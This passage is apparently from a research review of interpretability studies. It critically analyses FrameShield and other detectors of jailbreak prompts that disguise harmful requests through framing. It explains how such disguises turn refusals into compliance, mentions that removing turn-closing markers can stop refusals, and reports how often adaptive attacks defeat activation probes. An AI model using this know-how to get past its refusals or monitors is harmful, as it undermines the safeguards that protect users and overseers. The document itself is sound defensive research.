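Most methods did not, even at their best layer:

| Method | How it chooses what to swap | New entities | New prompts |
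|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Swaps everything | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learns features without labels, then selects some with a classifier | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | Finds directions whose removal hides the attribute from a classifier | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Learns a subspace that changes the answer when swapped | 56.5% | 57.3% |
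| Multi-task DAS | Also penalizes changes to other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

DAS rotates the activation into new coordinates and adjusts the rotation until swapping the first few coordinates produces the donor's answer. It is therefore trained using the model's output, whereas the adversarial probe is trained using only labels on the activations. ReDAct is closer to the probe, because none of its losses depends on the language model's output. The probe's scores of about a half suggest that directions chosen for reading an attribute are often poor for changing it.

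Huang and colleagues could separate a city's language from its continent, but no method they tested could separate its language from its country or its latitude from its longitude. The same pairs were hard for all five methods that learned from labels or answers, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than the methods. A prompt's goal and framing could be separable or not, depending on the goal and the framing.

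The results also changed with depth. From layer 8 of 32, multi-task DAS could change a city's country fairly reliably, but many of the other attributes changed with it. The Isolate score then rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. So the model's answers were already sensitive to the country information at layer 8, but the method could not separate that information well until about layer 16.

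### Why the choice of swap matters

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared swapping the whole vector with swapping learned subspaces at each layer. They started from a hypothesis about the steps in a task, predicted how each swap should affect the answer, and counted how often the model's answer matched the prediction. For multiple-choice questions, they hypothesized that the model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter.

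In Gemma-2-2B, swapping the whole vector transferred the letter at the last token of the last layer, where success was guaranteed because that activation determines the next token. The swap failed elsewhere because the vector also carried the option's position. A DAS subspace separated the letter from this other information at nearly every layer. The position followed a more specific path through the middle layers, where DAS found it first at the token for the correct option's letter and then at the final token.

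A profile made with whole-vector swaps would therefore show the letter only at the very end, while the learned subspaces revealed it almost throughout. The contrast was similar in the city task, where DAS worked well for a city's country at layers 18 and 19 of Gemma's 26. DAS was 67% accurate at its best layer and 57% on average, compared with 57% and 49% for whole-vector swaps. Half of the prompts asked about something other than the country, so swapping the whole vector could give the right answer only about half the time.

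An arithmetic task in *MIB* shows how a badly chosen donor can produce a false positive. The hypothesis was that the model represents whether to carry a one. For example, the base sum 17 + 75 = 92 needs a carry, but the donor sum 11 + 71 = 82 doesn't. Removing the carry from the base should lower its answer to 82. But copying the donor's tens digit, 8, would also give 82, so that answer wouldn't show whether the swap had removed the carry or copied the digit.

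With the base 17 + 25 = 42 and the donor 30 + 47 = 77, removing the carry should give 32, while copying the donor's tens digit would give 72. DAS appeared to find a carry in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B on donors like the first, but it failed completely on randomly chosen donors. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the apparent carry was probably the tens digit of the answer.

The same mistake is easy to make with framing. If the base prompt is the plain stain question and the donor is a film scene about the same stain, copying the donor's entire activation could produce a film scene about the stain, and so would a perfect framing swap. If the donor is instead a film scene about a hinge, copying the entire activation could produce a scene about the hinge, while a perfect framing swap would still produce one about the stain.

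Sparse autoencoders split an activation into separate features, which could serve as candidates for the right part to swap. In *MIB*, choosing among these features worked no better than choosing among the activation's own coordinates. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied RAVEL's test to a large collection of autoencoders. They encoded the activations for Paris and Tokyo, used a trained mask to copy selected features from the Tokyo activation to the Paris one, decoded the result and put it back into the model.

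Over the usual range of sparsity, the best design was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns features at several levels of detail, even though it reconstructed activations less accurately than some other designs. A low reconstruction loss, in ReDAct or elsewhere, therefore doesn't guarantee good separation. As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues also trained a DAS subspace together with a mask, which reached a Disentangle score of 0.87. Their score isn't directly comparable with the 60% to 66% in *RAVEL*, because they kept only the entities and prompts that the model answered most accurately.

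### Harm at one token, refusal at another

The studies so far separate information within one token's activation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a separation between the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn.

Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so Zhao and colleagues looked at harmless instructions that a model refused and harmful ones that it accepted. At the last instruction token, the activations grouped mainly by harmfulness, so an accepted harmful instruction was close to the refused harmful ones. At the last prompt token, they grouped by the model's response, so that instruction was instead close to the accepted harmless ones. Both tokens can attend to the entire instruction, so the difference must come from what the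 model computes at each token. Zhao and colleagues had also noticed that removing the closing marker could make a model stop refusing a prompt.

They then calculated a harmfulness direction from the first token and a refusal direction for the model's response. Adding either one to a harmless request could make the model refuse it, so ordinary steering couldn't show that the directions did different things. Their cosine similarity in Llama-2 was about 0.1, but the toy layouts showed that nearly perpendicular directions can still affect the same property.

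The reply-inversion test gets around this by using a question for which the two directions should lead to different answers. A request is followed by the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and the model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a request to make a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", as it should if the direction affects the model's assessment of harm. Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No".

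Readers have questioned what "refusal" means in this test, because the researchers count "No" as a refusal word even though it is a cooperative answer to the question. A model that refused would decline to answer. The cake example also can't show whether the refusal direction had any effect, since the answer was already "No".

The researchers' example of a harmful request is more informative. The model normally answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". A direction that represented harm should have left the answer unchanged, so this is good evidence that the two directions differ. But it also suggests that the refusal direction mainly makes words such as "No" and "Sorry" more likely, without necessarily representing a decision to decline. The researchers accept that refusal may be this shallow, and they expect mixed results if the question doesn't specify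 the two answers. It is therefore safer to conclude that the directions are distinct than that one represents a judgement and the other a decision. *HARC* (2026) builds on the distinction by fine-tuning models to couple the two directions across prompt and response tokens.

This suggests that a model could separate goal and framing across tokens as well as layers. A researcher who examined every layer at only the last prompt token might have found refusal and concluded that the model had no separate representation of harm. In the film prompt, the goal might be clearest at "tablecloth" and the plan to write a script clearest at the last token. ReDAct produces representations for every token, so Farzam and colleagues could check for this by reporting η² separately for different positions.

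### When the reply ignores what someone wants

People often share something they have made without saying whether they want praise or criticism. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether language models represent this difference and whether they act on it. The messages in each pair ended identically, for example with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." They differed in an opening sentence, which showed that the sender either was proud of the object or wanted to hear about its flaws. In this report's terms, the opening changes the goal because it determines what counts as a good reply.

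Kwon probed the activation just before the reply and tested the probe on phrasings it hadn't seen. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was 100% accurate at layer 24 of 36, compared with 48% for a classifier that used only the words. The probe also reached 100% in the other five models, but the models' behaviour was less consistent. When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B gave it without unwanted feedback only 65% of the time. Two other models did so 57% and 60% of the time, while the remaining three were already at 82% to 93%.

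Steering could improve the replies, but it took some searching to find out how. The difference between the average activations at layer 24 failed as a steering direction. Kwon then switched to the probe's weight vector and to layer 30, a relative depth of 0.83. The share of fitting replies rose with the strength of the push:

| Push at layer 30, as a share of the average activation length | Replies that gave recognition without unwanted feedback |
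|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 1.0 | 98% |
| 1.5 | Excluded because the text became incoherent |

This is a clear dose-response, but the doses are very large. At the full dose, the added vector is as long as the average activation, whereas Shi's main steering test on moral questions used about 14% of that length. Random pushes of the same size also had large effects. Kwon counted how many of 24 replies offered feedback after a push towards criticism, and subtracted the number after a push towards recognition. In Qwen2.5-3B, the difference was 14 for the learned direction and at most 13 for the 48 random directions.

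The main evidence for a delay between representing the intent and acting on it comes from steering at different layers:

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Probe accuracy | Fitting replies after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (65% without steering) | 11 | 0.31 | 76% | 60% |
| | 24 | 0.67 | 100% | 67% |
| | 28 | 0.78 | 99% | 100% |
| | 33 | 0.92 | 98% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (57% without steering) | 10 | 0.31 | 99% | 77% |
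| | 14 | 0.44 | 100% | 83% |
| | 27 | 0.84 | 100% | 87% |

The Qwen result is convincing as a description because the intent was perfectly readable at layer 24, but steering hardly changed the replies. The Llama result is weaker. Kwon concludes that steering doesn't yet work at layer 10 because its 95% confidence interval overlaps the interval without steering, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference. With 60 messages in each condition, a standard test comparing 57% with 77% gives a p-value of about 0.02. Steering may already have worked at layer 10, which would leave little or no delay.

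Kwon also acknowledges that a delay might be normal even for information a model uses. Measuring the delay for a feature the model is known to use would help settle this. The study shows that intent can be readable inside a model even when the model's behaviour doesn't fit it, but it doesn't establish that the unsteered model had the intent available and failed to use it.

The side effects are hard to interpret too. When Kwon applied the recognition push to requests for criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in another, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. The model should withhold criticism if the push changed the represented intent to "wants recognition", but it would also do so if the push simply suppressed feedback. Kwon argues against the second explanation on the grounds that the intent direction was nearly perpendicular to a direction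 for feedback, which is useful evidence but not decisive.

Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted raised the share of fitting replies to 93%, statistically similar to the result from steering. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the share to 45%.

### The same words as a command or as data

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, studied a distinction that is even closer to separating a request from its presentation. A sentence such as "Calculate 24 plus 76" can be an instruction to carry out or part of a note to summarize. They varied this role independently of whether the sentence had quotation marks:

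| Role | Plain form | Quoted form |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction** | Carry out the calculation | Carry out the calculation in quotation marks |
| **Data** | Summarize a note containing the calculation | Summarize a note containing it in quotation marks |

The experiment used 1,440 prompts per model, covering 60 contents and six families of paraphrases. In the strictest test, the training data linked each role with one surface form, and the test data reversed the link. A probe that relied on quotation marks should then do worse than chance. Instead, the probes had an AUROC of 0.924 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 in Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier based on length, punctuation and similar features scored 0.508.

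This controls for surface form better than most of the framing studies do. It doesn't control for every word, since the sentence that introduces the calculation has to differ between the roles. Testing on a new family of paraphrases partly addresses this, with an AUROC of 0.951 for Qwen and 0.943 for Llama.

To see at which layers the role direction affects behaviour, Yu and colleagues used 100 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair calling for a calculator and the other for a weather service. They replaced one prompt's value along the role direction with the other's and left the rest of the activation unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B, this swap never changed the choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but changed it in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. Replacing the rest of the activation instead changed only 4% to 7% of choices at those later layers. Probes could read the role at layers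 before those where the swap had a strong effect.

This success is odd because both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so they had the same role and differed in the tool they needed. If the direction represented only the role, swapping it should have made little difference. The direction may also represent the model's planned action, because in the role data an instruction led to a calculation and data led to a summary. Yu and colleagues caution that the experiment tests sensitivity along the direction and isn't a pure comparison of roles. The direction is also estimated separately at each layer, so it might reflect the role in early layers and the next action in later ones. If so, the two stages would reflect different information, and the apparent delay would need another explanation.

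### A swap test for goal and framing

A test of ReDAct could combine the best parts of these designs. Take the plain stain question as the base and the film scene about the hinge as the donor. At a given layer, keep the base's goal representation but replace its framing representation with the donor's. ReDAct's decoder, written $D$ here, can then turn the mixed pair back into an activation:

$$h' = D(v_g^{\text{base}}, v_f^{\text{donor}}) + \left[h - D(v_g^{\text{base}}, v_f^{\text{base}})\right].$$

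The term in square brackets restores the details that the decoder normally loses. If the two framing representations were the same, $h'$ would equal $h$ exactly and the model would run as usual. But those details might include some of the old framing. Karvonen and colleagues found that restoring the error often lowered autoencoders' Disentangle scores by about 0.02, so it would make sense to run the test both with and without the term.

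The researcher would put $h'$ back into the model, let it write a reply, and sort the reply into one of four cells:

| | Explains how to clean the tablecloth | Explains how to oil the hinge |
|---|---|---|
| **Film scene** | Only the presentation changed | The task changed along with the presentation |
| **Plain instructions** | The swap had no visible effect | Only the task changed |

The share of replies in the top row is the Cause score for framing, and the share in the left column is the Isolate score. Because both scores come from the same replies, the researcher can also report the share in the top-left cell, which count toward both scores. If Cause is 0.8 and Isolate is 0.6, that share could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. It is a stricter measure than the average of the two scores, since a swap that does nothing scores zero.

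None of these intervention studies performs this swap on goal and framing representations, so we can't infer from their results whether ReDAct's $v_f$ would pass this test. Researchers would also have to solve a few practical problems before they could interpret the test's result.

The first question is how to match tokens between prompts of different lengths. Changing only the last token's activations would leave the plain wording in the activations of earlier tokens, where the model could still use it. Using prompts of equal length, with the framing first and the request last, would allow swapping $v_f$ at every token. The procedure should then be repeated at each layer with that layer's module. At the last layer, changing the prompt's activations can directly affect only the first word of the reply, so a failure to produce a full film scene there would be weak evidence that the model doesn't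 use $v_f$.

The decoder is also a problem, because it is trained to reconstruct each activation from that activation's own $v_g$ and $v_f$, never from a mixed pair. If $v_g$ also contains the framing, as in the example with nine arrows, the decoder's output might not depend on $v_f$. Swapping $v_f$ would then have no effect, even if a probe could read the framing from it perfectly.

More swaps would help explain the result. Swapping in $v_f$ from a donor with the same framing but a different goal, such as the plain hinge question, should leave the reply unchanged. If this swap turns a stain answer into a hinge answer, $v_f$ contains the goal in a form that the model uses. Swapping $v_g$ instead should change the task and keep the presentation. Swapping the whole activation would show whether the chosen layer and tokens can affect the reply at all, and random changes of the same size would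 show how easily the reply changes in general.

Even with these controls, a failed swap wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use framing. The model might store copies of the framing information at other tokens or recompute it in later layers, which could also explain why removing Shi's style direction had almost no selective effect. If a swap failed at one layer, the next step would be to change $v_f$ at several layers at once.

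## Detecting disguised harmful requests from their framing

A representation can help to detect harmful prompts even if the language model never uses it, so detection is an easier test for $v_f$ to pass than a swap. Farzam and colleagues built FrameShield, a detector that uses $v_f$ to flag disguised requests, which keep a harmful goal and change its framing to win compliance. It was more accurate than an earlier detector on GoalFrameBench, but some versions seem to have flagged most of the harmless prompts too. FrameShield's best results are hard to explain unless $v_f$ contains information about the goal.

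### How a framing could turn a refusal into compliance

The reasoning behind FrameShield starts from the compliance formula introduced earlier, in which the framing weights a task's payoffs and the model complies if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a harmful task has a net payoff of +2 on usefulness and −3 on safety, and the threshold is 0:

| Framing | Weights | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
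| Plain request | (1, 1) | 2 − 3 = −1 | Refuse |
| Disguise that plays down safety | (1, 0.5) | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | Comply |

The task and its payoffs are the same in both rows. Any safety weight below two-thirds would have been enough to reverse the decision.

Farzam and colleagues borrow this model from expectancy-value theories of human attitudes, and they assume it rather than measure it. Researchers could test it by measuring how readily a language model complies with many goals in many framings. If there were only two considerations, every other framing's scores across goals would be a weighted sum of the scores for two suitable framings. But the formula leaves the number of considerations open, and with as many considerations as goals it could fit any results.

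The formula also gives a reason to doubt that framing is enough for detection. If stain advice with payoffs of (2, −1) is requested under the same disguise, with weights (1, 0.5), the model complies just as it would without the disguise, so there is no failure to detect. With payoffs of (2, −5), the model refuses either way. The disguise changes the model's response only for certain goals, but a detector that uses only the framing has to treat all three prompts alike.

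FrameShield doesn't estimate the weights, the payoffs or the threshold. It relies on a simpler idea, that disguised requests have unusual framings.

### Scoring how unusual a framing is

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run about 1,200 harmless prompts from GoalFrameBench through the language model and ReDAct to get their framing representations.
2. Whiten the representations. This means subtracting their average $\mu$, rotating them onto axes along which they are uncorrelated, and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. In symbols, $z = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top(v_f - \mu)$, where $U$ holds the axes and $\Lambda$ the variances.
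3. Remove the main components, the $r$ axes that together account for 80% of the variance among the harmless prompts.
4. Score a new prompt by adding up the squares of its remaining coordinates, $s = \sum_{i>r} z_i^2$.
5. Flag the prompt if its score is above the 95th percentile for harmless prompts.

To see the effect of the third step, suppose a framing representation has only two numbers, and harmless prompts have a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The first axis accounts for 97% of the variance, so the detector excludes it from the score. A prompt 2 units from the average along the second axis scores $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$, well above the threshold of 3.84 for one remaining dimension. But a prompt 30 units from the average along only the first axis, or ten standard deviations, scores zero, because the detector measures only deviations in directions where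 harmless prompts vary little.

If the harmless representations follow a normal distribution, the score has a chi-squared distribution. With 80 remaining dimensions, harmless prompts would score 80 on average, and the 95th percentile would be 101.9 (*Chi-Squared Critical Value Table*). A new prompt could score above 101.9 by being about 1.13 standard deviations from the average on every coordinate, or by being about 4.8 standard deviations away on one coordinate and typical on the rest.

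In theory, 5% of harmless prompts should trigger a false alarm, but the actual rate would be higher because the detector has to estimate the variances from a limited sample. If $v_f$ had 100 dimensions and 80 remained, estimating the variances from 1,200 prompts would raise the average score of new harmless prompts by about 9% or more, and at least 15% or so of these prompts would cross the theoretical threshold. The problem gets worse with longer vectors, which fits Farzam and colleagues' remark that the length of $v_f$ had a noticeable effect on detection.

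### Choosing a layer

FrameShield comes in two versions. One uses the model's final layer. The other selects a "critical layer" from the second half of the network with the help of 125 harmless and 125 harmful prompts. At each layer, it calculates Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}.$$

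For example, harmful prompts might average 100 and harmless ones 80 at each of two layers. If the spread is 20 at the first layer and 10 at the second, then $d$ is 1 at the first and 2 at the second, so the detector uses the second layer.

The critical-layer version therefore needs examples of harmful prompts, and it may do worse on disguised prompts that don't resemble those examples. It could also miss a better layer in the half it doesn't search. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that harmless prompts could be reliably separated from prompts written to get around safety training in early layers.

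On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the selected layer gave lower accuracy than the final layer. ReDAct's difficulty converging at some layers can explain only part of this, because the final layer was also a candidate and must have had a lower $d$ than the selected layer. A large $d$ apparently didn't guarantee that the 95th-percentile threshold was well placed.

### Results against JBShield

The main comparison is with the detector *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). It pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtracts their last-token activations, and takes the main direction of the differences as a "toxic concept". It derives a "jailbreak concept" in the same way from disguised and openly harmful prompts. JBShield flags a prompt only if its activations point far enough along both directions, so it roughly combines a goal signal with a framing signal. It needs only 30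 prompts of each kind for calibration.

These are the accuracies on GoalFrameBench:

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, final layer | FrameShield, critical layer | Critical layer, unseen goal categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
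| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The critical-layer version beat JBShield on all eight models, by margins ranging from one percentage point on Llama-3-8B to 28 on Qwen2.5-7B. The final-layer version beat it on seven, but on Llama-2-7B it scored 0.58 against JBShield's 0.73. JBShield had averaged 0.95 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so GoalFrameBench seems to be much harder for it.

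Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B have the same critical-layer accuracy and F1 to two decimals, on both familiar and unseen categories. Four matching figures from two unrelated models may be a coincidence, but they are worth checking for a copying error.

### Most harmless prompts may have been flagged

Accuracy alone doesn't show which mistakes a detector makes. F1 helps because it ignores harmless prompts that the detector correctly leaves alone. If $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ the share of all test prompts that are harmful and caught, then

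$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + (1-a)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{F_1(1-a)}{2(1-F_1)}.$$

The final-layer version on Llama-2-7B had an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.70, which means correctly flagged harmful prompts made up 49% of the test set ($c$ = 0.49). Correctly passed harmless prompts made up only 0.58 − 0.49 = 0.09, or 9%.

Farzam and colleagues don't state the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. But if they tested every model on the same mix, their figures fit together only if 47% to 52% of the prompts were harmful. With an even split, the figures imply roughly these rates:

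| Detector and model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FrameShield, final layer, Llama-2-7B | 98% | 82% |
| FrameShield, final layer, Vicuna-7B | 99% | 65% |
| FrameShield, final layer, Llama-3-8B | 68% | 4% |
| FrameShield, critical layer, Qwen2.5-7B | 87–94% | 0–7% |
| JBShield, Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 40% |

The Qwen2.5-7B result is excellent by this measure, and the detector outperforms JBShield on both counts. On Llama-2-7B, however, a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged about four in five, which is too many for the detector to be deployed, however many disguised requests it caught.

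Detectors that read activations often have badly placed thresholds. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) set a probe's threshold to block 1% of one collection of harmless prompts, and the probe then blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in another. The same probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts but none of 300 that attackers had adapted to the defences. Farzam and colleagues don't report a test against attackers who adapt to FrameShield. Zhang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on JBShield, which flags a prompt and then alters the model's activations, and the attacks succeeded at most 18% of the time on any model.

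### What happened with unseen kinds of goal

Farzam and colleagues argue that FrameShield should handle new goals "for free" because it relies only on framing. To test this, they split GoalFrameBench by goal category, such as fraud or misinformation, then built the reference distribution from some categories and tested on others. They describe the performance gap as relatively small in most cases.

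The critical-layer version's average accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.74. Three models improved and five got worse, including Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 0.94 to 0.65, and Vicuna-13B, which fell from 0.81 to 0.59. The final-layer version's average barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72, so most of the benefit of using the critical layer instead of the final one disappeared.

The test sets weren't comparable, though. The same calculation from accuracy and F1 shows that harmful prompts made up about a third of the unseen-category tests for the critical-layer version and about two-thirds for the final-layer version. When a third of the prompts are harmful, a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of about 0.67. Qwen2.5-7B's 0.65 is about the same, and Vicuna-13B's 0.59 is worse.

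In Qwen2.5-7B, the detector still caught about 90% of the harmful prompts, but it raised false alarms on roughly half of the harmless ones. This suggests that the representation doesn't capture framing alone, because a new goal in a familiar framing wouldn't then look unusual. But the categories might also differ in their typical framings, for example if prompts about fraud more often take the form of a friend's dilemma. A cleaner test would put the new goals into the same framings that the detector had already seen.

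The test may also be easier than it sounds. Farzam and colleagues describe leaving the new categories out of the reference distribution, but they don't mention leaving them out of ReDAct's training. If ReDAct was trained on those goals, it could do worse on truly new ones.

### The comparison on seed prompts

A second set of results compares FrameShield with more detectors on the disguised requests that served as seeds for GoalFrameBench. These requests came from an automated method in which one language model repeatedly reworded a request until another complied. The detectors include LlamaGuard, a language model trained to recognize harmful content; SelfEx, which asks a model to judge its own answer; and GradSafe, which examines the gradients that a prompt produces.

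FrameShield's accuracy looks far better here, but the numbers probably don't measure the same thing. All 12 results for LlamaGuard, SelfEx and GradSafe match Zhang and colleagues' published figures to two decimals. They were apparently taken from that paper, which applied the same attack method to its own set of requests. The JBShield figures come from there too, but from two different experiments:

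| Model (accuracy / F1) | LlamaGuard | JBShield, as compared with FrameShield | JBShield, original result on this attack method | FrameShield, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.86 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.64 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.53 / 0.69 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.85 |
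| Vicuna-13B | 0.76 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.62 |

For the last three models, the comparison uses JBShield's results on a different kind of attack, 70 prompts that people had shared online. This mismatch matters most for Vicuna-13B. JBShield scored 0.98 on the matching attack method, but the comparison uses its 0.79 on the shared prompts, so FrameShield appears to win with 0.89.

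The accuracies seem to have different definitions as well. If a test set contains only harmful prompts, every flag is correct, and a detector with accuracy $a$ has

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}.$$

For LlamaGuard's accuracy of 0.60 on Llama-3-8B, the formula gives 0.75, exactly as reported. It fits 11 of the 12 results for the three older detectors to within 0.02, all except SelfEx on Llama-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues say that their tests had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A detector that flagged almost nothing would then be about 50% accurate, but GradSafe's reported accuracy on Mistral is 0.05. So "accuracy" here probably means the share of harmful prompts caught, and the detectors probably raised no false alarms.

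FrameShield's figures don't fit the formula. On Mistral, an accuracy of 0.92 would give an F1 of 0.96, but the reported F1 is 0.64. There are two ways to read this:

- If 0.92 is ordinary accuracy, only 7% to 15% of the test prompts were harmful. A detector that never flagged anything would then score between 0.85 and 0.93.
- If 0.92 is the share of harmful prompts caught, about half of all the prompts FrameShield flagged were harmless.

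The accuracies aren't comparable on the first reading, and on the second, FrameShield has a serious false-alarm problem that its accuracy hides. Comparing F1 scores doesn't solve this, because F1 also depends on the mix of prompts. FrameShield's F1 is higher than JBShield's only on Qwen2-0.5B, at 0.92 to 0.85.

A fair comparison would run every detector on the same prompts and report detections and false alarms separately. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this for a different activation-based classifier, using about 105,000 prompts from sources unlike its training data. The classifier caught 59.5% of the prompts designed to defeat safety training and falsely flagged 3.7% of harmless ones. A production guardrail caught 28.9% at a similar false-alarm rate of 3.0%. So reading activations can give an advantage, but the seed-prompt results can't show that FrameShield has one.

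### Could framing alone explain the successes?

Suppose one prompt hides a harmful request in a film scene with a butler, and another uses the same scene to ask how to remove a wine stain. If $v_f$ contained only framing, it would be identical for both prompts, so FrameShield would give them the same score. It would flag both or neither, and misclassify one of them.

GoalFrameBench contains many prompts like this because Farzam and colleagues made harmless prompts by this kind of substitution. One of their published harmless examples has the same setup as a harmful one. The user is a consultant on a film script who has to explain in detail what a character does, and the prompt ends with a statement that it is all fictional.

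If a share $m$ of the test prompts belong to such matched pairs, a detector that uses only framing can be at most $1 - m/2$ accurate, even if it classifies every other prompt correctly. It could reach 0.94, the accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B, only if $m$ were at most 12%.

If the 1,200 harmless prompts in the reference distribution include harmless goals written in the same framings as harmful prompts, those framings will count as normal. A detector that uses only framing would then learn to ignore the disguises it was supposed to catch.

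Whether this rules out a pure framing detector depends on which prompts were in the tests. Farzam and colleagues mention only "harmful prompts from the rich GoalFrameBench dataset", although the F1 scores show the tests included harmless ones too. They also expanded a separate collection of harmless seeds, but don't say what share of the harmless test prompts came from each source. If few came from matched pairs, framing alone might have distinguished them from the harmful ones.

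Even matched pairs may differ in more than their goal, since GPT-4.1 could change the genre and mood to suit a new goal, as it did with the novelist's chapter. On the seed prompts, a detector might also rely on writing style, because an attacking model wrote the harmful seeds while GPT-4.1 wrote many of the harmless prompts. The probes in *False Sense of Security* relied on similarly superficial cues.

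Still, the most likely explanation for a result like 0.94 is that some information about the goal remains in $v_f$. The low η² for goal in $v_f$, about 0.19, is consistent with this because FrameShield discards the directions that account for 80% of the variance and magnifies the rest. Suppose harmful and harmless goals differ by 0.5 along a direction where the harmless prompts have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the total variance of $v_f$ is 100, this difference adds almost nothing to η², but whitening turns it into a gap of five standard deviations.

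### The case for useful leakage

Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some leakage to help detection, so they would not consider this a failure. Their decision model supports this choice. A disguise is dangerous only when combined with certain goals, so a detector should use information about the combination if it can.

But this defence conflicts with the claim that FrameShield handles unseen goals with no extra work because it relies only on framing. Without goal information in $v_f$, the detector can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one in the same disguise. But if $v_f$ does contain goal information, new goals can change the score, as they seem to have done in Qwen2.5-7B. High accuracy on matched pairs would therefore be evidence that the detector works, but also that $v_f$ doesn't cleanly separate framing from goal.

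JBShield has the opposite problem, because its toxic concept should respond to a prompt's goal and ignore the disguise. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 850 disguised prompts whose harmful content they had replaced with something harmless. JBShield wrongly detected the toxic concept in 23 of them on Llama-2-7B, but in 686 on Vicuna-13B and 692 on Mistral-7B. In the last two models, the disguise alone usually triggered the concept that was meant to track the goal.

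FrameShield needs the same kind of test, with results reported separately for harmful and harmless goals in each shared framing. If it flags both members of most pairs, it detects framing, but if it flags only the harmful member, $v_f$ contains something about the goal. It would also help to keep the goal fixed and change the framing. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of detectors that read a model's internal state, tests 850 harmful requests with and without the text that an attack adds. If FrameShield detects framing, it should flag far fewer of the plain versions than the disguised ones.

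Farzam and colleagues don't report running the same five steps on $v_g$, on the original activations or on the output of an untrained ReDAct module, but these comparisons would also be useful. If the original activations worked just as well, separating goal from framing would contribute little to the detector's success. If $v_f$ clearly beat the other three, the separation would be helping the detector, even with some of the goal left in $v_f$.
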